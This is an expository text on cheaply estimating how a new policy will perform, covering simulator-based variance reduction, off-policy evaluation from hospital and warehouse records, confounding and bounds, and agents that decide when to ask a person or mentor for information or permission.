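As k grows, the bracket approaches 1 − ρ². But ρ here is the correlation across scenes for a single policy, while most of the high figures in the last section compare different policies. A simulator can reliably distinguish a strong policy from a weak one and still predict poorly which scenes a given policy will fail in.

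The two groups' results cover almost the whole range. The robot-arm rows come from Badithela and colleagues and the others from *Sim2Val*.

| System | Correlation across scenes | Variance left by unlimited simulation | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, general policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | 99.8% | None |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | 0.07 | 99.5% | Almost none |
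| Robot arm, general policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 65% | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, single-task policy | 0.72 | 48% | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 1% | 138 real scenes did the work of 807 |

The two rows for the general policy use the same robot, policy and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality, and it produced most of the correlation. Without it, the simulator was not useful for predicting which scenes would go well. A correlation measured on a mix of easy and hard scenes may therefore be a poor guide to a trial whose scenes are all of similar difficulty.

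The arm's savings were smaller than the 1 − ρ² limit allows, partly because Badithela and colleagues subtracted the simulated score without first multiplying it by a coefficient. If the simulated and real scores have equal variance, this subtraction reduces variance only when their correlation is above 0.5. The team avoided the coefficient because it has to be estimated, and with few real runs the resulting confidence intervals can be too narrow. In their tests, which used a second simulator in place of the real world, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less reliably as the team added more simulation.

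The car's impressive result came from simulated scenes that reconstructed the actual drives, and the same driving policy produced both sets of data. Predicting real results under those conditions is much easier than predicting how a new policy will behave in scenes nobody has driven. For the four-legged robot, the researchers used 50 of their 200 paired tests to learn a correction to the simulator's results. The correction raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but it left only 150 pairs for the final estimate, and the variance of that estimate fell by only about 6%.

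Both techniques need scenes run in both simulation and reality, which can be hard to obtain. A later method, from *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), drops that requirement. It trains a neural network on whatever related data exist to predict the real score, then corrects the prediction with real runs that the network hasn't seen. Its largest reported gain, a 38.4% reduction in variance, comes from a driving test in which a more elaborate simulation stood in for the real world. It also reduced variance in a test on a real robot arm stacking blocks, with 5,000 simulated runs, 100 real ones and 200 photographs of starting layouts. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the paired version to fine manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

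For the necessity test, the awkward part is that ρ has to come from real runs. If an operator has 20 paired runs and measures a correlation of 0.8, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92, so unlimited simulation might leave 16% of the variance or 69%. Before a trial, the pairs can only come from the old lifting method, or from another site. The operator then has to assume that the simulator is as good at predicting the new method, which is the very thing it has never seen these robots do. (Even a well-measured correlation can go out of date as the robots wear.)

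### Hazards that are missing from the simulator

All these techniques estimate averages. *Sim2Val* lists this among its limitations, because an average can be excellent even when the system has a rare and serious failure. The problem is worse if the simulator leaves out the cause of the failure.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) shows how this can happen on a small scale. The researchers drove a miniature car around an indoor track, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A system that detected obstacles by laser failed in 4 of 8 real runs, hitting an obstacle twice and leaving the track twice. It completed all eight runs in simulation. When the researchers gave the system the obstacles' true positions, it completed every run in both settings. The real failures therefore came from detection errors, which did not appear in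 simulation because the simulated sensor data was perfect.

A second system, which steered from camera images, failed all three real runs in an unfamiliar room but none of the simulated ones. On the difficult indoor track, all five simulated runs failed but none of the five real ones did. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of error false confidence and the second a false alarm. False confidence can put a dangerous method on the road, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time or leads an operator to pass up a good method.

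One review covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 of them measured more than one of four things: sensor data, the vehicle's physical motion, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. So it is often unclear whether, for example, more realistic images make a simulated pass or fail more trustworthy.

Sometimes an operator can get the part missing from the simulator from real equipment without running the full trial. In the miniature-car experiments, driving the real car with simulated sensor data reproduced only 2 of the laser system's 4 failures, one of them at a different obstacle. Adding virtual obstacles to the car's real sensor data reproduced all 4, as well as the camera system's 3 failures in the unfamiliar room. The car could fail to detect a virtual obstacle without damaging anything. This worked because the missing cause lay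 in the sensors, which were now real, so the warehouse operator could not use a virtual box to learn how real cardboard gives way.

A clean simulated record is no evidence about a hazard that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 5% chance that half-crushed boxes can jam the gripper, and that if they can, they will jam it in one lift in a hundred. The simulator has no half-crushed boxes, so its runs would be clean whether or not the hazard existed. By Bayes' rule, the operator should still put the chance at 5% after a million clean simulated runs, but at about 0.3% after 300 clean lifts on the real floor.

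Those 300 lifts are informative only because the jam would be fairly common. If it happened once in a million lifts, 300 lifts without a jam would leave the 5% almost unchanged, and the operator would learn little more about this hazard from the week on the floor than from the simulator. Tests of self-driving cars have the same problem with road deaths. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, showing with statistical confidence that a car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of test driving.

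## What recorded data cannot tell

Another cheaper source for the warehouse operator is the log from the site where robots already lift the new way. Because it comes from real robots, it can include the jams and crushed boxes that a simulator leaves out. But it only records what the staff there chose to do, with their own boxes and for their own reasons. The operator needs to know what would have happened if those robots had followed a different policy.

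### Reweighting recorded episodes

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would perform from episodes recorded while another policy was in use. An episode is one complete run of decisions, such as a robot's shift or a patient's stay in hospital. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. At each step, the analyst takes the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action and divides it by the probability that the old policy had of choosing it. Multiplying these ratios over all the steps gives the episode's weight, w, and then

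estimated value = Σ(w × outcome) / Σw

Suppose the other site's robots picked one box in five at random for the fast lift, and the new policy would use the fast lift for every box. Each fast lift gets a weight of 5 and each slow lift a weight of 0, so the estimate is the average result of the fast lifts.

The method depends on coverage, which is how fully the records contain the situations and actions that the new policy would produce. Even when coverage is complete in principle, very few recorded episodes can match the new policy from start to finish. Suppose each episode has twenty steps, and the recorded action at each step has an 80% chance of being the one the new policy would take. The chance that a whole episode matches is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Out of 10,000 episodes, about 115 match throughout, and the method gives the rest a weight of zero.

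Statisticians measure what is left by the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of episodes if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one episode has nearly all the weight. The 115 matching episodes have equal weights, so it is 115 here. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, the standard error is then 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 10,000 episodes of the new policy. The operator could learn about as much by running the new policy for 115 episodes as from the entire log.

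The number of matching episodes depends heavily on the rate of agreement and the length of the episodes. With 90% agreement, about 1,216 of the 10,000 episodes would match. With 80% agreement but forty steps instead of twenty, only one or two would.

### Effective sample sizes in hospitals

Hospitals have large records and good reasons not to experiment, so researchers have often tried to evaluate new treatment policies this way. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested a policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose how much fluid to give and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment it recommended throughout. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most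 common choice matched just 167. (These figures count patients with a non-zero weight, so the effective sample size by the formula above could only be the same or lower.)

The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer decisions on which the doctors and the policy can disagree.

Sun and Tang (2025) had the same problem in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, with a test set of about 2,760 hospital stays. For their more stable group of policies, the effective sample size was between 26 and 50 when they divided the records into one-hour steps, and between 306 and 341 with eight-hour steps. Longer steps mean fewer decisions to match, but they can also hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. Sun and Tang also made each policy follow the doctors' estimated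 habits 10% of the time, which raised these figures.

Small effective samples are especially dangerous when an analyst compares many policies and picks the one with the best estimate. Among Sun and Tang's candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% where the effective sample was small, and fell as the sample grew. Survival under the doctors' treatment was 94%. Choosing by the estimate alone would therefore have favoured the policies with the least evidence.

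More records don't necessarily help. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review, points out that the additional patients may not have received the treatment in question either. A more reliable solution is to evaluate policies that stay close to current practice. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* achieved effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, against 1,000 for current practice, by giving advice only where doctors seemed to have several reasonable options for similar patients. But such a policy can't recommend anything doctors don't already do, and people are most likely to consider a real trial when they want to try something new.

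### The reasons behind recorded actions

Reweighting also requires the analyst to know why the recorded actions differed. If the analysis leaves out something that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, the estimate is confounded. In the standard medical example, given by Gottesman and colleagues, sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analyst who ignores how sick they were may conclude that a helpful treatment causes deaths.

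Confounding could also mislead the warehouse operator in the opposite direction. Suppose half the other site's boxes are sturdy and half are fragile. The fast lift damages 1% of sturdy boxes and 5% of fragile ones, while the slow lift damages 0.5% and 2%. The staff know the slow lift is safer for both types, and they use it for 90% of the fragile boxes but only 10% of the sturdy ones. In the log, 1.4% of fast lifts and 1.85% of slow lifts will have caused damage, so the fast lift will look safer. If the robots lifted every box the fast way, they would damage 3%.

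If the log includes the type of box, reweighting gives the right answer. Each sturdy box that the robots lifted fast gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each fragile one a weight of 1/0.1, and the estimate comes to 3%. If the staff judged the boxes by eye and wrote nothing down, the estimate will be wrong, and a million more lifts would make it more precise without correcting it. No statistical check on the log can show that it includes every such factor, so the operator has to rely on someone who knows how the staff made their choices.

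An algorithm's choices are easier to correct for than a clinician's, because an algorithm can log the probability of each action when it acts. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* notes that nobody knows these probabilities for human clinicians. Analysts have to estimate them from the same incomplete records.

A bad policy can therefore get an excellent score. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, the best-looking policy was never to give any fluid or blood-pressure drugs. The only patients who matched it were those whom doctors had left untreated, and they were at lower risk from the start. A popular informal check, which plots deaths against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received, also failed. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero for the learned policy, but the plots had the same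 shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody.

### The bounds that remain

When an analyst can't rule out confounding, the records still limit what the answer could be. In 1990, the economist Charles Manski showed how to calculate such limits without assuming anything about why people chose as they did. Suppose a share p of the recorded cases used an action, and a fraction d of those ended in damage. If every case had used the action, the damage rate would lie between

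p × d and p × d + (1 − p)

The lower limit assumes that the action would have damaged none of the remaining boxes, and the upper limit assumes that it would have damaged all of them. At the other site, p is one half for both lifts, so the damage rate is between 0.7% and 50.7% for the fast lift and between 0.9% and 50.9% for the slow one. Ranges calculated this way for two alternatives always overlap, so they can never show which is better.

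An extra assumption can narrow the range. If the engineer is sure that the fast lift would damage the remaining boxes at no more than five times the recorded rate, the upper limit for the fast lift falls to 4.2%. The narrower range is much more useful, but its reliability depends on the engineer's judgement.

For an action that nobody recorded, p is zero and the range is 0% to 100%. Parikh and colleagues similarly prove that, for a fleet of machines, the data do not determine an action's average result unless at least one machine tries it. The operator could still reason from similar actions. If the fastest recorded lift moves at 1 metre per second and damages 2% of boxes, and damage changes by at most one percentage point for every extra 0.1 metres per second, a lift at 1.2 metres per second would damage between 0% and 4%. That reasoning fails if boxes suddenly collapse above a certain speed,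 which a trial might reveal.

Even occasional use of actions missing from the records can make a policy's success rate hard to estimate. If a policy takes such actions in 5% of its steps, 64% of its twenty-step episodes will contain at least one. Without further assumptions, its success rate could then be anywhere in a range 64 percentage points wide.

### Improvements that the current policy never sees

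Records can also go out of date in a way that collecting more of them doesn't fix. Parikh and colleagues study an operator that keeps refitting its simulator to new data but always takes the action the simulator recommends. If an untried action gets better, the new data may not show it.

Their proof uses a single unit with two possible actions, which can be pictured as two order sizes for a shop. Order A always earns the same profit. Order B starts out worse, but its profit rises by D for every day on which the shop orders A. The shop's records contain only A's unchanging results, so refitting leaves the estimate for B where it was. A shop that switched to B after it had overtaken A would keep B's advantage at that point for all the remaining days. Waiting longer makes the advantage larger but leaves fewer days to benefit from it, and the best time to switch is halfway through. If n days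 remain when the two orders become equally good, a shop that never switches loses at least

D × (n/2)² − D/4

If D is $1 and n is 80 days, the loss is about $1,600. At 160 days it is about $6,400, because the loss grows with the square of the time. This is a made-up example, and the loss would grow more slowly if B's improvement levelled off.

The proof also assumes that refitting treats each order separately. An operator that knows how every order size would sell under low, medium and high demand may be able to work out the level of demand from its current sales, and so the value of an order it has never placed. It can't do this if two levels of demand produce the same sales, as they do when the shop sells out under both.

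Otherwise, the operator can detect the change only by departing from its current policy, and each departure costs something if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues calculate a minimum price. If p is the least that a departure costs, a method with false-alarm rate α and miss rate β must lose, on average, at least

p × (1 − α − β)

when there was nothing to find. With p at $10, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, the minimum is $8.50. This is less than the cost of one departure because a single departure might be enough if its result were perfectly clear. Sales vary from day to day, so a real shop would probably need several. A limit on the cost of departures therefore also limits the chance of detecting a change.

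### The vending machines

To see when departures are worthwhile, Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each day, every machine received one of six order sizes. The "unchanged" policy kept following the original simulator's recommendations. The refitting strategy re-estimated demand in each zone daily from sales under its current policy, using the inference from demand levels described above.

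A third strategy ran bounded experiments. Every 28 days, it used the simulator to consider one-day tests of different orders on some of a zone's machines. It accepted tests that it predicted would be worth their cost, until their total simulated cost reached a fixed budget. Two exploring strategies, UCB and Thompson sampling, had no budget and could depart from the recommended order on any machine. UCB adds a bonus to the estimated profit of orders with little data. Thompson sampling picks the order that looks best under a random draw from around the current estimates.

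The table shows results for when mistakes are costly because unsold stock spoils quickly and is expensive to remove. The gains are medians over five speeds of change, in scenarios where demand rose across the fleet. In the two zones where the change began, current sales did not show the rise.

| Strategy | Gain over the unchanged policy after a broad, hidden shift | Result when nothing had changed |
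|---|---|---|
| Bounded experiments | 72% | About 2% below refitting |
| Refitting | 51% | Comparison for the experiments |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 87–96% below the unchanged policy |
| UCB | 35% | 16–30% below the unchanged policy |

The experiments were less consistently superior than the gap between 72% and 51% suggests. They led refitting by 21 percentage points at one speed of change and 10 at another, but by no more than 5 at the other three. Thompson sampling did best of all at the two slowest speeds. Its losses when nothing had changed may partly reflect its settings, because each exploring strategy ran with only one configuration.

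In the other settings, tests were not worth their cost. When mistakes were cheap, the original policy already stocked the machines almost to capacity, so no strategy gained more than about 3%. When mistakes were costly but demand changed in only two zones, refitting gained 12% to 18% at all but the slowest speed if current sales did not show the change. Several levels of demand were consistent with those sales, but the best order was the same for all of them, so a test had a residual value of zero.

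The simulator was more useful for deciding whether to test than for choosing which tests to run. After a broad, hidden shift, when mistakes were costly, tests chosen at random from the same list did about as well as those the simulator ranked highest. All of these results come from one simulated business, so the boundaries between these cases could easily be different for a real one.

### Predicting performance from records alone

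An analyst can also use the records to build a simulator and run the new policy in it, instead of reweighting episodes. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SOReL that does this. It trains a group of models on the same records, each a slightly different guess about how the environment works, then trains a policy to perform well across them. The median result over the group is the predicted performance, and the spread of results measures the uncertainty.

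SOReL also checks whether that spread is believable by comparing the error of the models' average prediction on the recorded data with how much the models disagree. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the models are overconfident, and the operator shouldn't trust the prediction.

Fellows and colleagues tested the predictions on five simulated control tasks. On a task with a running robot, the average error was 120 points of reward, compared with 470 for the established method fitted Q-evaluation. This comparison left out datasets that failed the overconfidence check. On a task with a hopping robot, the errors were 70 and 550, but predictions for the hopping robot still differed widely from one model to another, so an operator would have had reason not to rely on the estimate.

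The researchers collected the data for these tests to cover a wide range of behaviour, but records from a working business or hospital rarely cover such a range. They acknowledge that predictions are inevitably biased when coverage is poor, and expect wider disagreement between the models to expose the problem. This should often work, but the check measures error only on recorded data, so models that share a mistaken assumption about an unrecorded action could agree and all be wrong. SOReL's prediction would then miss the discrepancy, as an ordinary simulator's would.

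### Using a few real trials to choose

An operator may have several candidate policies trained on the same records and want to know which to adopt. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *NeoRL*, tested this choice on 52 tasks, mostly with narrow records of the kind a cautious business would produce. They trained policies with seven methods and selected among them either by running them in the test environment or by off-policy evaluation on recorded data. They then ranked the results alongside the existing policy, with 1 as the best. When they selected by running the policies, the best training method had an average rank of 2.2 and the existing policy 4.9. When they selected using fitted Q-evaluation, the same method averaged 4.4 and the existing policy 3.3. Some candidates were better than the existing policy, but off-policy evaluation couldn't reliably identify them from the records.

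The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 4.7 points, as in the example with 115 matching episodes. The candidate with the highest estimate will appear, on average, about 7 points better than it is. A real trial of that candidate corrects the error, because the new results played no part in choosing it.

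Qin and colleagues ran each candidate for 1,000 episodes, which few operators could do. In 2021, Ksenia Konyushkova and colleagues proposed active offline policy selection, which needs fewer real runs. It starts from the off-policy estimates and uses a Gaussian process, the tool that Marco and colleagues used to tune their cart, to decide which candidate to run next. The method treats policies as similar if they would take similar actions in the recorded situations, so a real run of one also improves the estimates for the others. The operator can then use its trials on the candidates that could still be the best.

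Sometimes the operator can't adjust its plan after each result. A hospital that needs approval for each new policy, for example, might get only one round of real data. Huang, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Non-adaptive Online Finetuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the existing records to plan that round. For each model of the environment that fits the records, they simulate the data a plan would produce and the policy the operator would adopt afterwards. They first looked for the plan with the largest worst-case improvement, but that improvement was often close to zero for every plan. If the current policy is already the best one in even one model that fits the records, no plan can guarantee an improvement.

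Worst-case reasoning would reject almost any trial with a cost, even one with a large expected benefit. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) avoids this problem because it is an average. Huang and colleagues still use the worst case but exclude models in which there is little to gain. This lowers the chance of improvement but makes the improvement larger when it happens.

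## What asking people can and cannot settle

Records leave out much of what the people who made them knew. The staff at the other site could tell the operator why they chose the slow lift for some boxes. The maintenance engineer may know what a sudden load does to a joint. Asking them takes a few minutes, but they can only report what they already know, believe or want.

### What a question is worth

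A question is a small study whose result is an answer, so it has an EVSI like any other:

net value of a question = EVSI of the answer − burden on the person

The burden is the time and effort that answering takes, including the interruption.

Suppose the operator's only doubt is whether the fast lift will wear out the robots' joints, and it puts the chance of that at 30%. If the joints wear out, the new method loses $100,000, and otherwise it gains $40,000. The new method loses $2,000 on average, so the operator would keep the old one. If the engineer knew the answer for certain, asking him would be worth $28,000, because the operator would adopt the new method only in the 70% of cases where it gains $40,000. If he were right only 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, asking him would be worth $16,400.

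His error rate also affects the value of a later trial. If he says the joints will hold, there is still a 9.7% chance that they won't. A trial that settled the matter would then be worth about $9,700, more than the $6,000 cost of the week on the floor in the earlier example. An operator that treated his word as certain would value that trial at zero.

### Letting a language model decide when to ask

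Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into agents that run on large language models. Their motivating case is a user who asks for a flight to London without mentioning a budget or a departure time. At each turn, the agent either asks something or commits to an action:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It considers a small set of questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no.
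3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates its probabilities as if it had received that answer.
4. It subtracts a fixed cost from the expected improvement and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

The researchers tested the procedure on guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, choosing among three flights, and shopping online from a request with details removed. A correct diagnosis brought ten times the reward of a correct animal guess. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about the patient for several turns after a rule based on confidence would have stopped.

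Dong and colleagues compared it with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. They report that it matched or beat the best tuned rule in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and medical task as the penalty for each question increased.

| Cost per question | Best tuned rule | Value-of-information procedure | Difference |
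|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The paper presents the gain of 1.36 points as a result for high-cost settings, but the procedure lost to rival rules at the two highest costs. Those rules had an advantage because the researchers tuned them separately at each cost. Even so, the agent's score was negative at a cost of 0.20, so it would have done better to ask nothing. If its estimates had been right, each question would have been worth more than its cost on average, which suggests that it overestimated what the answers would add. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less accurate for diseases.

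They also acknowledge that a fixed cost per question is a simplification. A user who doesn't mind the first question may be annoyed by the tenth.

### Facts that matter only in combination

The procedure looks only one question ahead, which can make a useful question appear worthless. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks described there as ongoing work. In each task, the agent receives a request and some incomplete records, and a respondent holds the facts missing from both. A solver, which is a program that finds the best plan, scores any plan from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (impossible to carry out).

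The solver also calculates what each missing fact is worth:

value of a fact = min over plans of max{ loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true }

This is the loss the agent still risks with its safest plan. Unlike the EVSI, which is an average, it is a worst case and so requires no probabilities. It is zero if one plan is best either way.

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. These are three of the facts missing from its records:

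| Missing fact | Value if the agent knows only the records | Value once it knows the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Learning about the 25-minute ride limit is worth nothing on its own because a plan that is best according to the records already respects it. Once the agent takes the other facts into account, the shortest plan breaks the limit, and respecting it adds 14% to the distance. An agent that looks only one question ahead would not ask about the limit first, though it might ask later. If two facts were each useless without the other, like the coded message and its key, the agent would never ask about either because neither question would seem worth asking.

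A fact can also have a large effect on profit without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so learning it is worth zero once the agent knows the other facts. Learning the true price of maltose is worth 0.093 because it changes the best blend.

### Whether agents ask about what matters

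Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that change the best plan with look-alikes, such as vehicle 2's return time, that sound as important but don't affect it. An agent that reasons about its plan should learn more of the facts that change it than of the look-alikes. The researchers tested four language models with a simulated respondent whose habits they copied from real people.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Loss with facts missing | Loss with all facts given | Decision-changing facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
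|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the loss came from facts they hadn't found out. The three models that asked regularly learned a slightly larger share of the facts that mattered than of the look-alikes, but each task was run only once, so this difference is uncertain. It disappeared on the 17 larger tasks where the solver could prove which plan was best. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decision-changing facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

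The benchmark makes asking harder than it usually is, because the respondent answers only questions about a specific object. Asking "any other constraints?" gets no information, while a real dispatcher would probably mention something. But real people were not very forthcoming in the researchers' own study, in which 19 participants acted as respondents in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, even though the participants had the facts in front of them. The rate for an ordinary simulated respondent was 7%.

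The agent in that study still recovered well. Its first plan was impossible to carry out in 33% of sessions and its last in 8%, because even a rejection without an explanation shows that something is wrong. But this works only if someone checks the plan before anyone acts on it. The study's software could show participants whether each plan would work, while a warehouse manager would have to figure that out herself. If workers carried out a faulty first plan before she checked it, she would discover the fault only after boxes had been crushed.

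### Judging behaviour that nobody has performed

An agent can also describe a possible action and ask whether it would be acceptable. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a method called ReQueST. The agent first learns from recorded movements to predict what each action leads to. It then generates imaginary sequences of actions, and a user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. The agent learns a model of what the user wants from these labels and uses it to plan its real actions.

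Ideally, the agent would show the user the sequences with the highest value of information, but that value is too hard to compute, so Reddy and colleagues used four substitutes. The agent shows her sequences on which its current models of her wishes differ, sequences it expects her to like, sequences it expects her to dislike, and sequences unlike any it has shown before. The ones it expects her to like help catch mistakes, because some of them turn out to be bad.

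In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it afterwards. With ReQueST, the agent never entered the trap, while agents that could ask only about places they had visited failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed the training so that these agents would rarely come across the trap, and the "users" were programs that always gave the correct label. The result is therefore closer to a proof of concept than an estimate of what real users would achieve.

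The method also needs real data before it can generate imagined situations. Reddy and colleagues collected theirs by taking random actions, which may be unsafe, though they suggest using safe demonstrations instead. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied ReQueST in a three-dimensional environment and reports roughly a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires. It argues that this figure could approach zero if people can supply the initial data safely. It assumes that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe situations, and leaves open how well the method would work on a real robot.

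The agent can learn from a label whether an outcome is acceptable, but not whether the action would produce it. The engineer will correctly approve an imagined lift in which a half-crushed box keeps its shape, but the box may still collapse in a real lift. Answers about hypothetical behaviour are therefore affected by any discrepancy between reality and the model that generated the behaviour.

### Learning from a mentor

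Some theorists have worked out how much an agent could achieve if it could always ask someone what to do. In their proofs, the agent asks a mentor, a person or system that can choose an action on the agent's behalf.

An agent that cannot get help may have no safe way to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Of two untried actions, one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen shows which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because a trial would reveal the answer too late to use it.

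*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an extremely cautious agent with a mentor. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It defers to the mentor when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

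They proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its chance of asking falls towards zero. They also proved that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to cause it. The proof uses a doomsday model for each event, which matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, the agent can't distinguish the doomsday model from the true one by observation. If the doomsday model is among those the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

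If w is the probability that the agent initially gives the doomsday model, the guarantee holds with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.99999999. The calculations are also intractable unless the collection of models is very simple.

The proof applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the fast lift had never happened, an agent this cautious would probably leave the first one to the mentor, so someone would still have to run the trial. But the agent can outperform the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

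Plaut and colleagues proved a result with explicit rates for an agent that remembers situations in which a mentor has shown it what to do. In a new situation, the agent chooses a provisional action and looks for a similar remembered situation where the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its provisional choices.

They measure its regret, which usually means how much less reward an agent earns than the best possible policy would. Here it means how much less the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same start. Over T steps, with situations described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

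T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This grows more slowly than T, the number of steps, so the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both shrink towards zero, even though some mistakes are irreversible. They can shrink very slowly, however. Ignoring constant factors, over a million steps the agent would ask on about 3% of steps if one number described each situation, and on about 53% if ten numbers did.

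### What the guarantees depend on

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's way of choosing are both among the agent's models. If either is missing, their results no longer follow.

Plaut and colleagues assume that advice from one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. For example, they suggest that spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer. They note that without this assumption, no method can guarantee avoiding catastrophe. The assumption would fail in the warehouse if two boxes looked identical to the robot's sensors but only one had damp cardboard. The robot would treat the damp box as a close match for the dry one and crush it without asking. An agent also needs a reliable way to measure similarity, which Plaut and colleagues describe as comparable to a major unsolved problem in machine learning.

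Both performance guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so neither ensures that the agent performs well if the mentor is bad. An agent that causes an accident by copying a reckless engineer has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' definition. They cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can match the best policy, but only if the mentor never takes an unsafe action and has some chance of taking the best one. That result also assumes finitely many situations and possible worlds.

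The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, but the engineer may be asleep or looking after forty other robots. The agent will need him most at the beginning, when nearly every situation is unfamiliar. It loses time if it waits for him, but if it goes ahead, it faces "Heaven or Hell" again, unless some other assumption makes learning safe without a mentor.

Even a careful engineer who always answers may not know. He has never seen these robots use the fast lift, so he has to reason from joints he has repaired after slower lifts. Asking several engineers will help little if they all learned from the same manual. And some of the operator's uncertainty could only be resolved on the floor, because nobody yet knew how a half-crushed box would behave.

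### Information and permission

If an operator asks the site manager "Will this damage the floor?", the answer is information that can change the probabilities in the operator's calculation. "May we try this on Tuesday?" is a request for permission, so the answer changes which actions the operator may choose from.

The net value of a question is a reasonable guide to whether to ask for information, but not to whether to ask for permission. If the manager approves 99 requests in 100, asking her has very little information value because her answer is almost perfectly predictable, so a procedure like Dong and colleagues' might skip the question. But the operator still needs her approval because she has the right to refuse. Under the Nuremberg Code, researchers must likewise obtain consent even when they are sure the patient would agree.

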